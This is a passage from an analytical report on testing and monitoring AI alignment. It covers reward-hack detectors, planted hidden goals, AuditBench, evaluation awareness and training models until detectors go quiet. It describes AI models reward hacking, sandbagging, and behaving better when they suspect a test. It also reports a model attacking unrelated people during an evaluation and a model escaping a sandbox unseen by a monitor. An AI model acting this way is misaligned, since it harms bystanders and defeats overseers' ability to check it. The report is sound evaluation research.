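AI developers and governments can afford to give away tools that a start-up would have to sell. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2024, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) open-sourced Inspect, a toolkit for building and running tests of AI models. One non-profit, Meridian Labs, is now central to much of the field's shared tools. It took over Petri, Anthropic lists Inspect among its tools, and Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, is one of its founders.

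It's hard to charge for a testing framework when a good one is free. Apollo Research abandoned its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, because Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build. METR also runs its evaluations on Inspect. The commercial market has survived, though. Apollo still sells Watcher, and CrowdStrike's reported $495 million suggests that buyers will pay for additions to the free tools, such as live monitoring, hosting or support.

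The tests have had less secure support than the engine. Inspect Evals is a free library of ready-made tests, used by METR and the British and American governments' evaluators. In September 2025, its managers at Arcadia Impact, a non-profit, asked for $50,000 to keep it going. Promptfoo, by comparison, had raised about $23 million by then. Arcadia Impact had asked AISI to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff, up from 1.5, but received funding for only 1.2. The managers needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to answer most bug reports and code submissions promptly, and expected to have fewer than 45.

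Donors gave Arcadia the money, but the shortage lowered the quality of the tests. Users reported having to check the tests themselves before trusting them. Some tests crashed, while others failed silently, for instance by missing reward hacking or running with badly configured tools. Changes to software that a test relied on could also alter how it worked without anyone noticing.

The library has since grown from more than 90 tests to over 200, and a different non-profit, Generality Labs, maintains it. According to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the project now accepts code only from contributors approved in advance. Anyone else who finds a fault can report it and upload the logs. This may well improve quality, but fewer people can repair the tests directly.

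Shared tests make results easier to compare, but a flaw in one affects everyone who uses it. Suppose METR, Apollo and a government institute each run the same test from the library on a new model, and the test fails to detect a hack. All three get a clean result, and a reader who doesn't know they used the same test will count these as three independent confirmations.

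## Can an alignment diagnostic be tested against known answers?

Lipp and colleagues could measure scanners' recall against 192 real flaws from public records. Nobody has a comparable list for AI models. Evaluators have caught many models cheating on tasks, but there are few confirmed cases of a model hiding a goal that its makers didn't plant, and a model that hid one well wouldn't be on such a list.

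Researchers therefore create their own test cases. They train models to have a known flaw, or they collect records of agents at work and label those in which the agent cheated.

### People disagree about what a hack is

Suppose an agent deletes a test that its code fails, but another test still catches the bug, so the agent gains nothing. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts this as a hack because the agent tried to cheat. A monitor trained only on successful hacks learns to treat such failed attempts as clean.

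They compared the two definitions on coding runs by one model, Qwen3-8B. They measured AUC, the chance that a monitor gives a random hack a higher suspicion score than a random clean run. Guessing scores 0.5. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, monitors trained on successful hacks scored 0.882 to 0.987 on successful hacks but 0.133 to 0.650 on attempts. Monitors trained on attempts scored at least 0.962 on attempts. The same monitor can therefore score very well or worse than guessing, depending on which definition the labels use.

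Human reviewers disagree too. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) describes TRACE, a set of examples built by Patronus AI, which sells AI testing. An AI model wrote the examples, and three software engineers reviewed them and rejected about 19%. They rejected more of the subjective kinds, such as gaming a measure of code complexity.

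### Four teams and a planted goal

A model organism is a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw, so that researchers can test whether a tool finds it. Anthropic built one for a blind auditing game, in which the auditors don't know what the flaw is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, started from 52 invented biases of reward models, the AI graders that score answers during training. One was that the graders like recipes with chocolate in them, however unsuitable. The training had two stages:

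1. The model read AI-written documents that presented all 52 biases as real.
2. It practised exploiting 47 of them, and learned not to admit it.

The finished model also exploited the other five biases, which it had only read about. This suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing the graders, not just 47 separate habits.

Four teams then investigated the model:

| Team | Access | Found the planted goal? | Researcher-hours |
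|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model internals and training data | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model internals and training data | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | The same, but without one interpretability tool | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | No | more than 70 |

All three successful teams found the planted documents, roughly 450 among 4.5 million pieces of training text. Team 1 found them with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that often match recognisable concepts. Team 3 had agreed not to use this tool. But Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search by meaning would have found the same documents. The game is therefore better evidence for the value of training data than for the value of any tool.

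It may also have been too easy, because the planted documents stated the secret outright. The AI that wrote them kept reusing the same invented names, and Team 3 found its first planted document by accident when it searched for "Carlos Mendoza". The team was about to search for more sensible keywords, which would also have worked. If a goal emerged gradually from ordinary training, there might be no such documents to find.

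Rebuilding the model changed which methods worked. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the same goal in Llama 3.3 70B with a somewhat different training recipe. When the original model continued a sentence about "the assistant" instead of speaking as the assistant, 11.4% of its answers revealed something about the biases. The same method found almost nothing on the rebuilt model.

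### AuditBench and the tools that didn't help

One planted goal and four teams are too few to compare tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. It combined two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models.

An AI investigator, built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questions each model and finishes with ten guesses. The audit succeeds if any of the ten is right. The researchers ran it 16 times per model with each of 13 tool configurations. Some of the results:

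| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with help | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with help | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with help | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering a question. In prefilling, the investigator writes the beginning of the model's answer and the model must continue it. "With help" means that a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for the investigator. Without this help, the same three methods did no better than ordinary chat.

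Some tools produced correct evidence that the investigator then failed to use, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the "tool-to-agent gap". They give three reasons:

- The investigator neglected good tools. It never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.
- Bad leads distracted it. Honesty steering adjusts a model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the adjusted models often confessed to faults they didn't have.
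- It misread good evidence. One model's flaw was to grow more and more peppy as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, and the investigator took it for flattery.

A vendor could therefore truthfully report that its tool finds evidence of a hidden behaviour even if the tool does not improve customers' audits. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5, which is well behind the best models of late 2026, would probably use more of the evidence.

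Petri scored low, but the researchers used its first version with its standard scenarios, which mostly offer chances for sabotage and weren't written to find these 14 behaviours. It did help the investigator find one of them, a habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without it. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which made Petri, so they had little reason to make it look bad.

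The success rates don't measure false alarms, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour and the investigator isn't penalised for wrong guesses. The list of 14 behaviours is now public, and an investigator that knew it and named ten at random would succeed 10/14, or 71%, of the time, a higher rate than any tool achieved in the test.

### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

The way a flaw gets into a model strongly affects whether tools can find it. In AuditBench, the investigator's success rate, averaged over the tools, was 51.3% on the easiest of the four groups of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

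Some models show their flaw more often than others, which could explain part of this difference. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for that in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the quirk showed up about equally often. Four tools that read a model's internal activity still gave very different results depending on the training method. The quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into the model's original training, which is closer to how a real flaw would arise. A vendor that tests its tool only on models with a flaw added at the end of training may well get an inflated score.

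Testing on planted flaws can also understate how well a diagnostic works. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) show in *How to train your model organism* that planting a flaw can damage the rest of the model. Researchers had trained one published set of models to answer only yes or no, and one of these models gave no reasons when asked to explain its decision. An auditor might fail on such a model because it can barely hold a conversation. Across 19 models from the *Lottery* project, one of the tools worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76.

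The test situation can be unrealistic as well as the flaw. Petri normally invents the software project and the instructions that a coding agent sees, and the inventions often look fake. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri real ones to work with. They measured the effect with a "realism win rate":

1. Take the transcript of a Petri audit and the transcript of a real coding session.
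2. Show both to an AI judge and ask which is the test.
3. Repeat with other real sessions, and count how often the judge picks the wrong one.

A judge that couldn't tell them apart would be wrong half the time. In audits for reward hacking, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%.

This is a real improvement in how the tests look, but the metric doesn't measure how many hacks Petri finds, and the model under test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, hacked about as often as before. The real sessions came from 25 transcripts of the first author's own work. Real materials also helped little in a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, because the situation itself made it clear that it was a test. The next section covers whether models behave differently when they notice a test.

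### Labelled transcripts

Correctly labelled records of what agents did are enough to test whether a monitor recognises a hack, so a tester with only that question doesn't need a model organism. METR (2025) published a collection of such records, called MALT, because it had been using AI monitors in its own evaluations without a good way to check them.

MALT has 10,919 transcripts from 21 models, but only 103 are unprompted reward hacks. METR found these by looking for odd scores, searching for keywords such as "cheating" and having AI models screen some transcripts, so any hacks that none of these methods caught are missing. METR also looked for models that deliberately underperformed but found none, so it instructed a model to do so.

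The best monitors caught 80–90% of the bad runs while flagging 5% of the clean ones. The hypothetical monitor in the discussion of alert fatigue had similar rates, and only 15% of its alarms were correct when 1% of sessions contained a hack. METR warns that a good result on MALT is neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real-world risks.

The clean transcripts have problems too. METR's reviewers checked 1,014 of them. METR presumes another 8,229 are clean but expects about 6% of those labels, or nearly 500, to be wrong. Not all of the mislabeled transcripts will be reward hacks, but they outnumber the confirmed natural hacks by almost five to one.

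### What "89.7% F1" means

*rewardhackwatch* (2025), the record of a free detector's code repository, soon advertised a MALT-based result of "89.7% F1 on 5,391 trajectories". F1 weights precision and recall equally and is high only if both are high. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall, but if 3.6% of runs are hacks, its F1 is about 7%.

The 5,391 trajectories include the ones used for training. According to the detector's model card, *RewardHackWatch*, the test set had 1,077, and the author set the detector's threshold for data in which 3.6% of runs are hacks. That would put about 39 hacks in the test set. All the figures on the card fit a detector that caught 35 of the 39 and raised four false alarms:

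- Precision and recall are both 35/39, or 89.7%, so F1 is too.
- Eight mistakes in 1,077 give an accuracy of 99.3%.

With only 39 hacks, the true recall on similar data could easily be anywhere from 76% to 96%. The project's own page, *RewardHackWatch*, gives the same precision and F1 but a recall of 84.2%. The page's three figures can't all be right, because its precision and recall would give an F1 of 86.9%.

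The labels are also less reliable than they appear. METR's reviewers checked only 2,690 transcripts in all of MALT, so nobody had checked at least half of the 5,391. A rate of 3.6% would also mean about 194 hacks among the 5,391, but METR counted 103 natural ones. The rest are presumably other kinds of misbehaviour, or runs in which METR had told the model to misbehave.

The detector's author, aerosta, discloses several limitations that the 89.7% F1 score does not convey. According to the model card, the detector scores zero on one family of hacks, in which the agent swaps part of the software for a stand-in. The card also warns that the threshold needs resetting wherever hacks are more or less common, and a buyer may not know how common they are. The project page says that nobody has yet shown the detector to work on other kinds of agent, and aerosta calls it a prototype in the launch post,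 *Show HN*.

According to its Ecosyste.ms page, *envfuzz*, the program that attacks RL environments with scripted cheats, had perfect precision and recall on 12 artificial environments, seven with a flaw and five without. The developer built them to exercise the same four classes of attack that the tool uses, so a perfect score mostly confirms that the program works as intended. The page warns that the scores were not measured against a real reward model. Even if the seven flawed environments had been a random sample of real ones, a tool that catches only 65% of flaws would catch all seven about 5% of the time.

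### Another model, another task, another kind of hack

A buyer will use a detector on agents and tasks that weren't in the vendor's test. How much of the score carries over depends a lot on what changes.

A detector's performance seems to drop most when it is tested on a different kind of hack from the one it was trained on. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77 for detectors trained on flattery and tested on padded answers, or the reverse. When either the training or the test hack was cheating on code, the AUC was 0.55 to 0.62, not much better than guessing. Results can also vary between kinds of hack that sound similar. A hackathon project, *HackWatch* (2026), reports an F1 of 0.97 on 150 planted cases, and it scored 1.00 and 0.75 on two kinds of code hack kept out of training.

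*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that monitors caught a larger share of some models' hacks than others', mostly because the models hacked different tasks. On the 70 tasks where every model hacked, the monitors did about equally well on each model. A monitor's catch rate may therefore fall with a new model simply because that model hacks tasks where hacks are harder to spot.

Some methods carry over to new tasks. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) describes a tool that looks for answers that score well because of their appearance. The tool rewrites an answer in a different format with the same content, then changes the content and keeps the format. If the score drops more when the format changes than when the content changes, the tool flags the answer. On 1,200 human-labelled cases, it had a precision of 74% and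 a recall of 79%, and its F1 fell by only one to three points on new tasks. The small drop makes sense because the tool tests the grader's weakness directly and doesn't need to recognise a particular model's style. However, it would be little use against an agent that deletes tests.

### The nearest thing to an independent comparison

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, October 2026), a study led from the University of Toronto, compared how well six language models detect reward hacks. The researchers put eleven public collections of reward hacks into a common format and tested the models on 5,021 examples from six of those collections. All the models got the same instructions.

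The best model had an AUC of 0.962 and was right more than 93% of the time. But the four strongest models with complete results did worse on MALT and TRACE, which contain the kind of long, tool-using agent sessions that companies want to monitor. Their accuracy was 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower there, and the share of hacks they caught was about 25 to 28 points lower.

The false alarm rate varied widely by model. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged 2.2% of clean examples and GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3%. If 1% of sessions contained a hack, a rate of 0.23% would keep false alarms to a fifth of all flagged sessions. Even 2.2% is nearly ten times that rate.

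This is useful, but the contestants were cheap general-purpose models with a fixed prompt. There seems to be no equivalent for the diagnostics that companies actually sell, such as Watcher or White Circle's software. The strongest models would probably have done better, too. Patronus AI's test on TRACE used some of the best models of January 2026, and even there GPT-5.2 scored only 45% on single transcripts and 63% when it could compare several. (The company's paper describes the 63% as the share of hacks found, but by its own definition the figure is an F1 score averaged over hacks and clean runs.)

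Deshpande and colleagues found that detectors often treated a hack as legitimate because the user in the transcript had accepted the work. This mistake is worrying in a product meant to catch what users miss.

### Hacks in code are easier to check than hidden goals

A defender of these products could reply that most of them look for reward hacks, and reward hacks in code are usually visible. If an agent has rewritten the test, a reviewer can compare the old and new versions. If it has memorised the expected answers, its code will fail on new inputs. Jiang and colleagues kept 12 hidden tests per problem for this reason.

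Researchers can also build tasks that reveal any cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants opportunities to cheat and uses a program to record whether the agent takes them. Other researchers write coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating.

The reply is largely right. In *RH-Detect*, the four strongest models with complete results were 98–100% accurate on cases where an agent had tampered with the code that computes its reward. METR found that seeing a model's private reasoning made little difference in detecting reward hacks, because the evidence is in the code. But the reasoning was essential for detecting deliberate underperformance, because there is often no other evidence of it.

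But running a second set of tests isn't always enough to identify cheating. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI describes a testbed it built of about 750 coding problems, with weak graders and one secure grader. A solution counted as a hack if it passed a weak grader but failed the secure one. Many of these solutions were honest attempts with bugs that the weak grader had missed.

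Inspecting a tool's reports doesn't reveal the hacks it missed. A confirmed hack shows what the agent did, but not whether it would do something worse elsewhere. A supplier's proof that its tool detects hacked tests doesn't show that the tool detects deception or hidden loyalties, even if the same dashboard reports all three.

### What a credible test would contain

A tester could put together a much better examination from parts that already exist:

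- **Hidden cases.** Suppliers shouldn't see the cases in advance. METR published only 7,179 of MALT's transcripts and kept the other 3,740 back, partly to have an unseen set.
- **Cases made by outsiders.** Apollo Research chose the failures on which it tested Watcher, and *envfuzz*'s developer built all 12 environments. An outsider is more likely to think of a hack that the supplier didn't.
- **Several model families.** After EleutherAI trained two models on the same 13 kinds of hack, GPT-OSS 20B used new kinds in about 25% of cases without being asked, and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%. A test on one family could easily miss habits of the other. For hidden goals, the tester should also vary how the flaw gets into the model.
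- **Clean controls, and plenty of them.** To show with 95% confidence that a monitor flags no more than 0.23% of clean sessions, a tester needs about 1,300 clean sessions without a single false alarm. MALT has 1,014 that a person has checked.
- **A list of misses.** Recall should come separately for each kind of hack, with the number of cases. With 200 hacks of one kind, a measured recall of 90% is accurate to within about four points. An overall score can hide a kind that the tool never catches.
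- **A rerun after every release**, of the diagnostic or of the models it watches. Grok 4.1 Fast disappeared from the service that Quan and colleagues were using before they had finished testing it. AuditBench tested the first version of Petri, which is now on its third.

For reward hacks in code, the main obstacle is labelling enough sessions. Hidden goals are harder, because even a test with all six features would measure only how well a tool finds goals that researchers planted.

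## Does a diagnostic keep working once models and their makers adapt to it?

Unlike source code, an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, though only if the model is fairly capable. Its maker may also keep training it until the diagnostic finds no problems, which can make the diagnostic unreliable even if the model doesn't recognise the test.

### How often models recognise a test

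Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by counting the runs in which the model's written reasoning mentions that it might be in a test. In a talk summarised as *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for an experimental model trained by reinforcement learning.

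Some tests now make models suspicious much more often. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately do badly, if it understood that a high score might block its release or lead its maker to remove some of its abilities. OpenAI reports in its playbook that the model still answered correctly, scoring 100% on two versions of one test and 99.6% on another. But in 52% of the sandbagging samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% in the counterfactual versions. The model probably became suspicious because it was threatened with consequences for a high score.

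AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering that possibility is weaker than believing it. The 52% and 96% figures also come from different tests with different criteria, so they don't measure a trend.

A falling rate can be hard to interpret too. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo found spoken awareness of being tested in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have mentioned them less often.

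### What awareness proves about behaviour outside tests

Awareness of being tested proves very little alone, because a model could recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. To find out whether awareness affects behaviour, researchers have to vary the awareness and see whether the behaviour changes.

Awareness of being tested can make a model look better behaved than it is. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 in which researchers altered the model's reasoning about being in a test. Covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed such reasoning, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted it. When Anthropic damped the internal activity associated with tests in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

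The effect may differ sharply from one release to the next. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a researcher who helps build a cheating benchmark added a line to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. For Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34% to 7%.

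Fable 5.2 also cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5 on the whole benchmark. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw, and peralice's impression is that it lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. This was a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it's right, a benchmark that compared models fairly well in October could be misleading in November.

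Models can also do worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. This fits peralice's result, since the added line told Fable 5.2 what the benchmark measured.

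A model can be wrong about being in a test, with worse consequences. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often used invalid reasoning to conclude that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

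I think the recommendation to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation is right, because otherwise any misbehaviour could be dismissed if the model called the situation a test. But good behaviour shouldn't get the same weight when the model suspects a simulation. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

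A clean result is weaker evidence if the model often recognises the test. Suppose a tester does 100 runs on a model that misbehaves in 20% of the runs in which it suspects nothing and never in the others. The more often the model recognises the test, the fewer failures the tester can expect to see.

- If the model suspects a test in 52 of them, the other 48 are informative. The chance that all 48 are clean is 0.8⁴⁸, or about 1 in 45,000.
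- If it suspects a test in 96 of them, only four are informative. The chance that all four are clean is 0.8⁴, or 41%.

By this reasoning, Apollo's GPT-5.5 result is more reassuring than it seems from the 52% of samples with clear signs of test awareness. The model answered almost everything correctly, including in the other 48%. However, it may have recognised some of those tests without writing that it had.

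### Honesty that depends on the grader

A model may behave well for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo and OpenAI, defines reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one example, when a user asked for a random odd number but a stray piece of text indicated that a grader would reward even ones, the model answered 4.

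Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model can hack out of habit, for instance by always skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about the grader, while a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as it believes that good behaviour earns a high score.

Simply telling a model what the grader wants is an unreliable way to measure this, because the model may not believe it. So the researchers changed its beliefs by training:

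1. They took two copies of the same model.
2. They trained one copy on invented articles, papers and textbooks in which the grader rewards one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another.
3. They trained the other copy on the reverse.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and subtracted the second copy's rate of using the first style from the first copy's.

If the first copy used the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The conflict with the leadership is needed because, without it, a model might follow the grader on the assumption that everyone wants the same thing.

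Højmark and colleagues applied this to several checkpoints, or saved versions, from a capabilities-focused training run of o3 that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on. The gap stayed small in comparisons that didn't involve the grader, such as the user against the leadership.

They then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but can't finish the task without it. In another, it faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports for a regulator. In both tests, the model's belief about what the grader rewarded affected its honesty far more at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

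The method passed some sensible checks. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to hack rewards, and the average gap was 86 points for the trained model compared with 33 for the original. The method also identified which authority each of three other models had learned to please. These checks used coding style, so the honesty results are less validated. Because the o3 checkpoints had no safety training, the study doesn't show that released models are honest only to please the grader.

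Still, an alignment diagnostic is also a grader. A reward-seeking model could score very well on an honesty test because it infers that the test rewards honesty, then deceive a customer whose instructions seem to reward finished work. A customer can't easily check for this because the method for doing so requires training two copies of the model.

### Fixing a model until the test finds nothing

A diagnostic can also fail because of how a model's maker uses it. Suppose 1,000 models have a flaw, and a detector catches it in all of them. Each maker tries to fix the flaw until the detector no longer finds it. Each attempt removes the flaw with probability 0.3, hides it from the detector with probability 0.1 and leaves it detectable with probability 0.6.

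| Attempt | Flaw removed | Flaw hidden | Flaw still visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 100 | 600 |
| 2 | 180 | 60 | 360 |
| 3 | 108 | 36 | 216 |
| All attempts | 750 | 250 | 0 |

All 1,000 models eventually pass the detector, but 250 of them still have the flaw. Each attempt at a fix has a 10% chance of hiding the flaw from the detector and a 30% chance of removing it, so the flawed share is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 25%, however many attempts a maker needs. This happens even though the detector had 100% recall on the original models and nobody tried to cheat.

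The probabilities are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If fixes hid the flaw three times as often as they removed it, 75% of the models that tested clean would still have it. That could happen if a maker trains directly on the detector's score, because changes that only hide the flaw improve the score too.

Real training has produced at least a hint of the problem. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Apollo and OpenAI report that training models against one type of covert behaviour cut the rate of covert actions across 26 tests from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The rate at which the models said they were being tested also rose, from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. The researchers think greater awareness of being tested probably caused part of the improvement. For o3, the 2.2-point rise in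 stated awareness is too small to explain most of the 12.6-point fall in covert actions, unless the model often recognised tests without saying so.

A held-out test, which the maker doesn't see or use to choose fixes, would catch some of the hidden flaws. If it catches 80% of them, 200 of the 1,000 apparently clean models fail, and 50 of the 800 that pass (about 6%) still have the flaw.

But if the maker learns the held-out test's results and trains against them, the test can stop being useful, because fixes that fool both tests will probably become more common. If such fixes again succeed with probability 0.1 per attempt, the share of flawed models returns to 25%. The tester could report only pass or fail, but then the engineer wouldn't know what to fix. A supplier that gives detailed feedback therefore needs to keep introducing new tests.

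Records of the fixes help in a different way, by showing which kind of fix was tried last. This matters because the 25% could be an average of quite different cases. Suppose half of all attempts repair the cause, such as a faulty grader that taught the model to cheat. These remove the flaw with probability 0.45 and hide it with probability 0.05. The other half train the model not to produce the behaviour that the detector flagged. These remove the flaw with probability 0.15 and hide it with probability 0.15. The averages are still 0.3 for removing the flaw and 0.1 for hiding it. But after a silent result, the flaw remains in 10% of the models whose last attempt repaired the cause, and in 50% of those whose last attempt trained away the flagged behaviour.

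Without the record, a customer can't tell these models from each other or from a model that passed the first time. An assessor would have to examine the training run as well as the finished model to get that information.

### Tests built from real use

One response to evaluation awareness is to build tests from ordinary use so that they resemble it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write a new one. The company then counts the bad answers.

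GPT-5.2 apparently couldn't distinguish these simulated conversations from real ones. It classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% for some conventional benchmarks.

OpenAI also tested the method by registering forecasts for 20 kinds of bad behaviour before releasing GPT-5.4 and comparing them with real use afterwards. Across several GPT-5 models, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically produce a forecast of about 7 or 15. The worst errors were around tenfold. Few alignment diagnostics come with forecasts that later events can prove wrong. The maker also could not have trained on the new conversations that keep arriving.

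Agents are harder to simulate because they use tools that change things. OpenAI had another AI model simulate the tools in tests based on 120,000 sessions by its staff's agents. When that model had enough information about the original session, the simulation fooled a judge 49.5% of the time, close to the ideal of 50%. Petri reached only 32.8% with real materials, although the tests differed.

The method is much weaker for rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million has about a 10% chance of containing it. A model might also misbehave mainly in situations that haven't come up yet, such as those created by a powerful new tool.

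Outside testers don't have OpenAI's conversations. The company tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The method is still useful for comparing models at that level of error, which is rather encouraging for independent testers.

### Reading internal activity

If a model recognises a test but doesn't mention it in its output, its internal activity may still show that recognition. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool made from two copies of the model. One copy turns a snapshot of internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a written description. The other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the numbers accurately, so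 the description has to carry information about the original activity.

Anthropic used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so. Apollo cites an analysis of Mythos Preview that used related methods and found unspoken awareness of being tested in 6.5% of cases and spoken awareness in 0.8%.

Accurate rebuilding doesn't guarantee that every statement in the description is true, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods. A customer who knows that a model recognised a test still doesn't know how that affected its behaviour. Anthropic reported that internal readings linked awareness of being tested to a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for giving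 little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Anthropic's Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that reading models' internal activity has become more urgent because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn this activity into text, but its interpretability team judges that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

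Apollo argues that internal signals are harder to suppress through training than visible behaviour. Apollo would benefit from the deeper access it is asking for, but the argument is plausible. The selection problem remains, though. If a maker retrained its model until the internal monitor found nothing, it would still be unclear whether the flaw had gone.

### Monitoring in deployment

A monitor such as Watcher observes the agent doing real work, so it doesn't have to predict real behaviour from a test. It can also catch a flaw that every earlier test missed. But it works only once the model is in use, which is late for a hospital or an insurer that wanted a verdict beforehand.

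Models are also becoming harder to monitor. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than they expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says that GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. When a model can solve problems this way, a monitor that relies on written reasoning has less to examine.

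AISI also had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can do, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The researchers used a pre-release version with its safeguards off and asked it to try to escape, so the figure measures ability and not inclination. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

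AISI still considers monitoring useful, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines it with fixed tests, simulated deployment and adversarial audits, in which auditors try to make the model misbehave. Using several methods makes sense because a model that recognises a fixed test may still show misaligned behaviour in ordinary work. But a customer can usually monitor only its own agents, while the AI developer holds most of the real conversations, the internal activity and the record of attempted fixes.

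## Would AI developers open their training to outside assessors, and pay them?

An assessor who tests only a finished model can't find out how often its developer trained away a warning sign. That requires examining the training itself, and the developer decides who may do that. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began giving outside assessors access, though OpenAI allowed much less than its chief executive had promised. It is less clear whether developers would also pay for such assessments.

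### What an assessor could learn from a training run

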